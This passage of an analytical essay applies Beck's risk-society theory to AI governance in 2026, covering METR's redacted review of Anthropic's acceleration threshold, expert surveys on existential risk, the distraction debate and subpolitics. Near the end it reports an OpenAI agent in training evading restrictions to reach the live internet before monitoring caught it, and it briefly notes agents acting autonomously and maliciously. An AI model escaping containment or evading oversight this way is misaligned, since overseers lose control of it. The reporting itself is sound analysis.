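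A company also has a commercial reason to hide the same information. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Both reasons can apply to the same paragraph, and a reader who cannot see it cannot tell which mattered more.

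The security argument is also much stronger against publication than against confidential inspection. A regulator can read a training log without posting it online, and the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets. A second evaluator could check METR's reasoning under the same restrictions, or Anthropic could release some of the evidence once competitors could no longer gain much from it. These measures would carry risks, since regulators can suffer break-ins too. But the need to keep a method from competitors does not mean that the developer alone should decide who sees it.

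### What counts as proof

METR's main published evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Bot Mutiny gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that the interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, and other reasonable choices in the analysis produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR's overall estimate also rested on evidence it could not publish, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

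Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain ten points a year on an index like this, so the threshold is 20. METR's main calculation would put the current pace at 19, with a confidence interval of 15 to 28. Nobody can tell from such a measurement whether the company is above or below the threshold.

The choice of baseline could also change the answer. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress the company has observed without significant help from AI. If Anthropic once sustained gains of 12 points a year without such help, the threshold would be 24 points a year, and a pace of 19 would fall short.

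METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. If the pace had doubled from ten points a year to 20, AI would account for eight of the extra ten points, and progress without it would be 12 points a year. That is enough under Anthropic's policy, which requires only that automated research plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, though it would fall short if the rule were that AI must double the pace by itself.

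In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra explains why this is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Models improve through larger training runs as well as better methods, so if only the methods speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computers for their experiments, so their labour must speed up more than the methods do. If experiments and labour matter equally, she estimates that labour must become four to nine times faster. She raises this to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up. Her estimate is close to the poll figure, but her calculation is rough and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

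METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report concerned a smaller numerical difference. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was accelerating its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

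Anthropic's public statement was accurate if the factor was 1.97. But a reader could reasonably have taken "less than a factor of 2" to mean 1.3, and would not have guessed that the company thought it might already be over the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not, so the complaint was mainly about what the public had learned of the uncertainty.

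Anthropic's decision to count expected progress makes sense for an early warning, because by the time an acceleration shows up in test scores, the research behind it has already happened. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, especially when the company does not publish it. The November 10 filing gave no indication of which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

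In her blog post *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to speak of "verifying" companies' safety claims. She says nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and the companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that scientists who do not profit from faster AI can form their own views and notice when an evaluator has been too friendly to a company. METR's report on Anthropic could not fully meet this standard, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

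Many people who heard about the report did not get even the published evidence. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is a fair one-line summary, but it omits the wide range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

The AI Act divides the burden of proof between developers and the European Commission. A developer has to assess and document its model's risks, but unlike a drug company, it does not need a regulator's approval to sell its product. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk after the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". If the evidence on loss of control remains as ambiguous as METR's evidence on acceleration, the Commission and the developer could argue for a long time about whether a concern is substantiated.

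### Who decides on precaution and compensation

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop developing more capable models. According to Zinner, the company instead plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Zinner also lists plans for ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether Anthropic's models behave as intended, and risk reports that outsiders review. The policy makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

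A reasonable argument for that reservation is that the danger may not fall if one developer stops and a less careful competitor carries on. But the reservation leaves Anthropic to decide whether it has reached a dangerous stage, what precautions to take, and which further precautions must wait for others. METR can criticise these choices. The Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but only if the model causing the danger is within its jurisdiction.

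Courts mostly decide compensation. A revised EU directive on defective products, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, covers software. People who suffer injury or property damage must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a judge can presume either point if it is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This answers part of Beck's second question as well as his fourth, because it changes who loses a case when nobody can trace the cause. The directive could help someone injured by a faulty medical AI system, but nobody could be compensated after human extinction. Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, not to victims.

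The people who would suffer from a catastrophe have little say in how AI risk is defined. The AI Act creates an advisory forum that includes civil society as well as industry, but its members can only advise. Consumers and workers in Europe can at least vote for the politicians who write such laws. An AI catastrophe could also kill people in Lagos or Lima, who have no vote in Brussels or Washington and no seat on Anthropic's board. Beck warned that decision-makers often export danger to poorer countries or future generations, and that national legal systems are badly equipped to deal with this.

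### How far Anthropic controlled the definition

Anthropic wrote the threshold, supplied the data, chose what to redact and announced the result, which may suggest that it controlled the whole process. METR has also admitted that its need for good relations with companies affects its work. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which describes a pilot scheme with several developers, says that METR offered them a "silent exit option" and was fairly reluctant to contest redactions. In some cases METR left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

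But Anthropic does not seem to have complete control, since METR was able to say publicly that the company's August report understated the acceleration. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's February risk report, finding that the evidence did not adequately support the claim that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because later evidence suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields. But METR did not review whether Anthropic had been right to leave non-public evidence out of the February report.

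METR says that donations fund it, so it does not depend on AI developers for its budget. But developers have given it access to their models and free use of them. Developers can withhold that access, and an evaluator of unreleased models cannot do much without it. This gives METR a reason to choose its disputes carefully even when nobody threatens it.

It is also uncertain whether METR changed Anthropic's mind. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold five days after METR published, and it must have seen METR's text earlier to redact it. But Anthropic had already warned investors on November 2 that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and it had its own data. METR may have hastened the decision or reached a similar view at about the same time.

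The finding may also have been partly welcome to Anthropic. Faster AI research alarms people who fear loss of control, but it can attract investors, and Anthropic was about to sell them shares. An outside finding that a profitable model was too dangerous to release would strain the arrangement much more. Anthropic could then refuse further requests or redact more of the evidence. METR could say so publicly, but only a government could compel the company to hand the evidence over.

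## Disagreement among experts and rivalry between kinds of risk

A company can defend a dangerous product by drawing attention to a different danger. Beck's example in *Risk Society* was nuclear power, which looks less alarming the more people fear climate change. He expected this tactic to become more common. Once scientists had lost their monopoly on defining risk, every industry, ministry and campaign group could put forward the definition that suited it, and each new risk would make others look larger or smaller. Beck (1986) asked how a society could prevent, minimize, dramatize or channel the risks it produces, so his question covered how risks are publicized as well as how people are protected from them.

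Beck (2009) added in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* that when such conflicts take place in the media, they undermine institutions' claims to objectivity and truth. In the dispute over AI, people who put extinction first and people who put present harms first both appeal to expert opinion, which they can do because surveys of experts have produced very different figures.

### Surveys of AI researchers

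In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. A year later a team at University College London asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only about 3% named existential risk. Both surveys recruited people who publish research on AI.

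*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from June and July 2024. The team invited 99,516 authors with papers on the preprint server arXiv and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. Of these respondents, 3,718 answered the question about their main worry, and the team sorted each answer into up to three of 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, appearing in 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk appeared in 3.4%, or about 126 answers. *Nature* reported the 3% figure in April 2026, nearly two years after the survey.

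These shares depend on how the team defined its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), disempowerment (1.0%) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) separately from existential risk. Combined with existential risk, these come to as much as 10%, about the same as malicious use. But combining categories also enlarges the other side, since nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Karanam, the survey's main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that the 3% figure gives an incomplete picture.

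Surveys also differ in whether they ask for researchers' main worries or for probabilities. A researcher could honestly tell one survey that election misinformation worries them most and tell another that the chance of extinction is 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities because it treats them as having special access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions never specified how extinction would happen. He called such vague scenarios a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should establish whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

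Grace has a point, because the UCL question cannot settle that. O'Donovan and colleagues nevertheless advise policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Their figures don't support this advice, because the most common worry may not be the worst danger. In 2019, for example, few doctors would have named a new coronavirus as their greatest worry.

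Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated". At least a fifth of the respondents must therefore have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a risk can be both exaggerated and worth a researcher's attention. But campaigners and sceptics could each quote the result that supports their case, even though both results come from the same people.

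Field found that the answers formed two clusters. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool, think future systems will have no goals of their own, and expect people to be able to switch off any that misbehave. Others see it as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Experts with the first outlook tended to know less about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for the argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist shutdown. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

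The evidence for that suggestion is weak. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation may run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four texts, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and opinions hardly changed. One short passage cannot replace a course of reading, but it should probably have had some effect if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle.

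The comparison between professions needs even more caution. Safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But safety researchers made up only 9.3% of respondents, probably seven people, since all nine of their published averages are multiples of one-seventh. Most of them had also come through the Cambridge fellowship that funded Field's work.

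### What counts as a catastrophe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) reported more alarming results in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, taken from a classification developed at MIT, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming that governments and companies added no new precautions, the experts gave catastrophe by 2030 an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

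"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. A million people is about one in every 8,000 alive, and Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage. The researchers originally set the financial limit at $10 billion but raised it because some of the harms already cost more than that each year.

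The finding therefore covers catastrophes far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. In their own study, the risk closest to loss of control was misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend. The experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, or 9% if governments and companies took "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions. Those estimates include cases in which a misaligned system causes $100 billion of damage and is then switched off.

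Nobody can simply combine the 18 figures either, because one disaster could count under several headings. If each risk had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or 85%. If the risks overlapped completely, the combined chance would be only 21.5%, the study's figure for the highest single risk, AI with dangerous capabilities. The study did not ask experts for a combined probability.

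The count of 18 risks with a probability of at least 10% is not very firm. False information, one of the five risks the experts considered most severe, had a probability of 12.8%, but its 95% confidence interval, from 8.9% to 18.1%, extends below the 10% line. Saeri and colleagues describe that line as a convenient reference level and their figures as summaries of belief. A headline in the project's public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that 18 risk areas "carry" at least a 10% probability, although the sentence below it attributes the figure to experts.

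The choice of experts may also have raised the estimates. Some nominated themselves, and all rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the people estimating the size of a danger were those who had chosen to study it. Each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. When all the experts could choose three top concerns from the whole list, no more than 26.8% chose any one risk. Overreliance on AI came eighth among these concerns but only 20th in severity.

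Selection can distort the results of smaller surveys much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes 89 people who attended an event at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 50% before the event and 70% afterwards. They had chosen to attend, so neither figure is strong evidence of what other people think. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about people at a summit on existential security, similarly wrote that AI ethicists were unlikely to attend such a summit.

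Even with a broader panel, one number can hide enormous disagreement. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. This 3% is a probability, whereas UCL's is a share of people. According to another comment on the same forum post, the tournament's estimates ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to about 37% at the 95th.

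Experts agree more about current AI systems than about future ones. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged existing systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously. Experts disagree most about how far these abilities will develop and whether people can manage them.

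### Experts and the public

Experts generally expect more good from AI than the public does. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of AI researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public in a 2023 British government survey. Yet when choosing specific harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The UCL survey of researchers was international and the public survey was British, so small differences between them mean little.

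Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked directly about loss of control and extinction. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic experts, most of whom worked in Germany. Each person rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from 71, on how likely they were within ten years and how positive or negative they would be. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

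| Within ten years, AI ... | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Value, experts | Value, public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | −80.8 | −43.4 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | +18.1 | −50.8 | −45.8 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −21.6 | +25.9 | −47.9 | −43.5 |
| supervises our private life | +61.1 | +55.6 | −66.7 | −50.6 |

Both groups considered extinction within ten years more unlikely than likely, but the experts were much more confident of this. The two groups' ratings for loss of control fell on opposite sides of the midpoint. The gap probably isn't due to sampling error, though only about 25 experts rated each scenario.

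The last column is a reason not to read the numbers too literally. Members of the public rated the destruction of humanity about as negatively as personal loneliness, and less negatively than AI supervision of their private lives. Presumably few Germans hold this view on reflection. The typical respondent finished the survey in under ten minutes, and Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that such quick ratings capture feelings more than considered judgements. If so, the survey is better evidence that the public is uneasy about losing control of AI than that it has weighed extinction against other harms.

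The experts' lower estimates do not settle who is right. Brauner and colleagues point out that experts forecast only slightly better than laypeople. They also found that benefits influenced experts' overall opinion of AI about three times as much as risks did, compared with twice as much for the public. People who build or study AI for a living have professional reasons to notice its benefits, and people whose jobs it might replace have reasons to notice its dangers.

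### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates automated decision-making, has published a forceful version of the charge that the AI industry profits from talk of extinction. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, starts with a meeting in New York in December 1953, where American cigarette executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have a new strategy of saying that their products might one day wipe out civilisation, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers can control these products.

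Kayser-Bril points to the events of 2023. In March, Elon Musk and some other executives signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. European politicians were negotiating the AI Act at the time, and their concerns included discrimination and deepfakes. Policy documents from the American government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 had not listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning that company heads had signed in May, and moments later praised voluntary rules designed by the industry. She later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

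*Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that existential risk had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. But the timing doesn't show that companies drew official attention to existential risk in order to escape regulation. ChatGPT had appeared a year earlier, and independent scientists such as Hinton and Bengio were giving the same warning. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the March letter, so they broke no promise by carrying on. Musk, who did sign it and founded his own AI company that year, is more open to that accusation.

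The AI Act is also hard to reconcile with the charge. It became law in 2024 with a ban on social scoring, and its special duties for the most capable models partly reflect fears about loss of control. Politicians who wanted a weaker Act mostly argued that strict rules would hold back European companies, which does not depend on extinction risk.

Beck's nuclear example also differs from the AI case because a reactor operator who talks about the climate is pointing to harm from coal that others burn, while an AI company that warns of extinction is pointing to its own future products. On the face of it, that is a reason to stop the company. The warning helps the company only if people also accept that someone will build the technology anyway and that this company would be more careful than its rivals. Critics would do better to dispute those two claims than the warning itself.

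A House of Lords committee has also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, although it said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the committee's view, argues that neither side of the usual debate has thought enough about poorer countries. Misinformation campaigns had already done damage in Kenya and elsewhere before today's language models existed. A programme against "present harms" could still neglect Kenya if its designers considered only London or Brussels.

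In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential threats from AI, while others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not tone.

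Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The existential headlines strengthened belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not weaken belief that AI could cause immediate harm. That belief rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller rise was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

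One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 limit. In the larger third experiment, such readers rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the one in the second experiment looks unlikely. Perceived likelihood of immediate harms did not fall in either experiment.

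In the third experiment, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd given that existential harms include the end of humanity. This resembles the German ratings of loneliness. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones. That wording fits the mixed results better than the paper's title does.

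News about extinction could distract from biased software by making voters stop caring about it, which would let politicians ignore the problem without losing much support. The experiments make this route to distraction less plausible. But participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, so the results do not show what years of such coverage would do. The control group had also lived through the publicity of 2023, so the experiments could measure only the effect of a little more exposure.

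Kayser-Bril's accusation is about institutions, which have to make choices that survey participants don't. A person can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence has less time for hiring software, and a research council has limited grant money to divide between them. Lobbying may also work without changing public opinion, if a company persuades a few officials to accept a voluntary code.

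To test the charge properly, researchers would have to compare drafts of the AI Act from before and after the spring of 2023 and trace particular changes to meetings with companies. They could also check whether funding for existential risk research was new or came from budgets for research on discrimination. If it was new, harm to discrimination research would be much harder to show. Even proof that companies had used the warnings cynically would not make the warnings false, just as warnings about climate change are not false because the nuclear industry benefits from them.

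### The widening meaning of safety

People who disagree about which danger deserves priority often also disagree about what "safety" means. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from the engineering definition, under which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI the word has undergone "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual expansion of ideas about harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It now also covers aggression between adults at work, online messages, and acts that were not repeated or intended.

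According to Fearnley and Habli, the concept of safety has similarly widened to cover new kinds of harm. It now includes existential risks and systemic injustices, such as hiring software that disadvantages women. It also includes milder harms than the injury, death and severe psychological damage that engineers traditionally counted. Some AI researchers, for example, now test whether a chatbot leaves its users anxious or lonely.

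Existential risk fits this account only partly. Fearnley and Habli class it as a new kind of harm because it concerns humanity's control over its future as well as physical injury. Their classification is reasonable for cases where people survive but lose that control. But a machine that killed everyone would be unsafe by the oldest standard in engineering, which is whether a machine physically injures people.

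Fearnley and Habli do not decide whether the expansion is good or bad overall. It can encourage developers to consider harms they would otherwise miss and to specify which harms they mean. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It requires the developer to name the harms it has considered and explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. If a company says only that its model is "safe", it may mean that the model refuses to help with bombs, while a job applicant may wrongly conclude that someone has checked it for bias.

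Defining AI safety broadly causes confusion and conflict. After the 2023 summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the American agency for workplace safety also had to prevent discrimination and find work for people who had lost their jobs. Other researchers object to including existential risk, partly because they don't want their work associated with effective altruism or longtermism, two movements that have promoted its inclusion. Fearnley and Habli also mention "safetywashing", in which developers present a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

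The choice of word has practical consequences. Britain's AI Safety Institute at first listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among its safety concerns. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. Discriminatory software was no less harmful after the change, but people worried about it had lost grounds for asking one of the best-equipped public bodies in the field to address it.

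### Rivalry between states

Governments also compete over how to define AI risk. In the commentary *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025), a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that this is why countries that agree AI may threaten human survival return to competition as soon as a conference ends. Nobody can prove to everyone else whether the greatest danger from AI is mass unemployment, discrimination or a superintelligent takeover, whereas everyone can measure the blast of a nuclear weapon.

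In Dong's account, the United States talks about existential risk from frontier models, which makes Silicon Valley companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe talks about ethics and trustworthy AI, where it can use its experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a "global public good" and argues that a few nations should not monopolise it. Companies do something similar when they choose safety benchmarks that favour their own methods. Dong concludes that a state gains power when others accept its definition as scientific consensus.

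This comes close to Beck's idea of relations of definition, with states in place of industries. But the commentary cites few documents to support its accounts of national positions, and those accounts are too neat. The EU's code of practice covers loss of control, for example, so existential risk is not only an American concern. Dong is also gentler on China than on its rivals. Dong explains how the American and European definitions serve particular industries and skills, but presents the Chinese one as an appeal to humanity's common interests that also challenges Western dominance. The essay first appeared in *China Daily*, a state-owned newspaper, and is itself part of the contest over how to define AI risk.

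Dong's point does apply to the surveys. About 79% of the experts in the Delphi study came from Europe or North America. The UCL survey was available only in English, and only 8% of the respondents who named a country worked in China. A Chinese official could fairly ask whose consensus the surveys represent. Broader recruitment would help, although experts in any country might be reluctant to contradict their government's position.

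Dong argues that calling AI risk "constructed" does not deny that it is real, and recommends "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries try different rules and learn from one another. This could work well for many present harms. If one country bans discriminatory hiring software and another only requires companies to disclose it, researchers can compare the results after five years, and the less successful country can change its law. The plan is poorly suited to existential risk, because a country with weak rules might let a company lose control of a dangerous system, and people in countries with strict rules would die too.

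## Political decisions made inside companies and expert bodies

Dong's proposal assumes that governments choose how their countries develop AI. In 2026 companies made many of the most important choices themselves, including when to train a new model, how to test it and when to stop. These choices are examples of what Beck called subpolitics, because they shape society but no parliament or government makes them.

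Beck used the word "subpolitics" for two kinds of politics that reduce parliament's importance. Expert subpolitics takes decisions away from voters. It happens inside companies, laboratories, professions and standards bodies, where people usually regard their decisions as business or science. Subpolitics from below is action by citizens, campaign groups, dissenting scientists and employees, often with help from courts and the press, that gives people a say between elections.

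### How parliaments lose control of technology

Beck begins with two roles that people play in an industrial society. As citizens they vote, and governments need their consent, while in business they pursue private interests without needing anyone's consent. In 1900, changing the tax on looms required a majority in parliament, but a mill owner needed no vote to buy looms that put half the town's weavers out of work.

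Beck argued that people tolerated this because they equated technical progress with social progress. Rising living standards made up for lost jobs and polluted rivers, and technology seemed to follow a course nobody could change. "Progress replaces voting", he wrote, because people had agreed in advance to consequences nobody had named.

Beck thought that leaving political decisions to companies and experts became hard to defend from the 1970s, as microelectronics, nuclear reactors and human genetics began to change society more than most laws did. He claimed that in expert subpolitics, where experts make such decisions outside formal politics, larger changes have less legitimation. By legitimation he meant the public's grounds for accepting that the decision-makers had the right to decide. A bill to move the school holidays goes through debates and votes, but a plan to automate most office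 work may need only a company board's approval.

Parliaments then administer developments that they did not plan and cannot shape, but must still justify to voters. Ministers ask experts where a technology is heading, but the experts don't know either, because they are pursuing a discovery or a profit. The ministers eventually present the result as their own policy, arguing that there was never an alternative.

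The history of the EU's AI Act partly fits this description. The Commission's 2021 draft had no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, partly in response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released without needing any legislator's approval. The Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2026.

Beck's account makes parliaments look weaker than they are. They wrote the laws that let companies and scientists make political decisions, and they can change those laws. Germany's parliament voted in 2011 to close the country's reactors, and the last ones shut down in 2023. Beck also never measured legitimation, so his inverse relationship is a suggestive generalisation rather than a finding. He accepted that states keep real power over foreign policy, the military and the police. He also expected that once people recognised companies' decisions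 as political, regulators and journalists would ask about matters that managers had treated as private, and the managers would have to answer in moral terms.

### Standards and accountability as politics

The same complaint applies to some bodies that exist to control technology. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, a paper for a 2024 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Bogiatzis-Gibbons describes most AI accountability procedures and technical standards as subpolitical, because engineers, academics and professional campaigners debate questions of value among themselves. They share methods, standards of evidence and a limited range of future employers, which narrows what they disagree about. Bogiatzis-Gibbons includes the conference itself in this criticism.

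In child protection, experts can set a maximum error rate for software that predicts which children are at risk, but most accountability schemes never address whether a government should use such software at all. Holding a designer responsible may also come too late. Kentucky withdrew an error-prone program for detecting welfare fraud, but automation had already eroded its social workers' skills, and they did not recover them.

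Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes two levels of democratic control. The "weak" form covers only governments' own use of AI. Citizens would know which systems their government uses and why, specific laws would authorise each use, and a supervisor independent of the executive would enforce those laws. The model for the supervisor comes from the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen, who wanted a separate branch of government to audit and impeach officials, as Taiwan now has. The AI supervisor could restrict a system or shut it down. Even this weak form is demanding, as Helsinki and Amsterdam already publish registers of the AI systems they use, but many entries lack basic figures on accuracy or fairness.

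The "strong" form extends to private companies and gives the people affected by a system a binding say. A national citizens' assembly would decide which purposes AI may be used for, and a successor assembly would periodically reconsider those decisions. Other bodies would make rules for particular sectors. The body for elderly care, for instance, might include representatives of old people, care workers, care-home owners and their software suppliers.

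The paper answers several objections:

- **Public control would stifle innovation.** Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that the public would set purposes and limits without directing every technical decision, and that states have long balanced technical progress against other goods.
- **Ordinary people do not understand AI well enough.** They would not choose training data or accuracy measures. They would decide which values matter and question experts who disagree with one another, because a single group of experts could capture the assembly.
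- **Assemblies would compete with parliaments.** A law could give them a limited task and a fixed term.
- **Companies own their systems and may do as they like with them.** AI often relies on public subsidies, free software and other people's data, so a claim to absolute ownership is weak.

Giving an assembly time to learn works less well for frontier AI. Its members could hear two experts disagree about whether AI research is accelerating, but redactions like those in METR's report on Anthropic would hide much of the evidence from them. They would also need a legal right to read confidential material.

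Bogiatzis-Gibbons also focuses on how people use AI, arguing that governments can rarely control who builds it because many kinds of model require only coding skills and a laptop. But frontier models require enormous data centres, which governments can find and inspect. Loss of control may also begin during training or testing, before an assembly has any use to approve or forbid. Bogiatzis-Gibbons deliberately discusses ordinary AI, but adds that a stronger kind might permanently end the possibility of control, which would make democratic control more urgent.

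### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

In 2026 two frontier developers made prominent decisions to stop or delay work. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

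The first assumption was wrong, but the second seems to have held. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in Beijing Business Today (北京商报), the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

OpenAI ended that training run. It then suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped using them with tools such as web search. The public could still use ChatGPT. OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defences to look for others. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to October 1, after an 11-day pause. About three weeks later, on October 23, the company announced that it had resumed, with tighter security and no internet access for frontier training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes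 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

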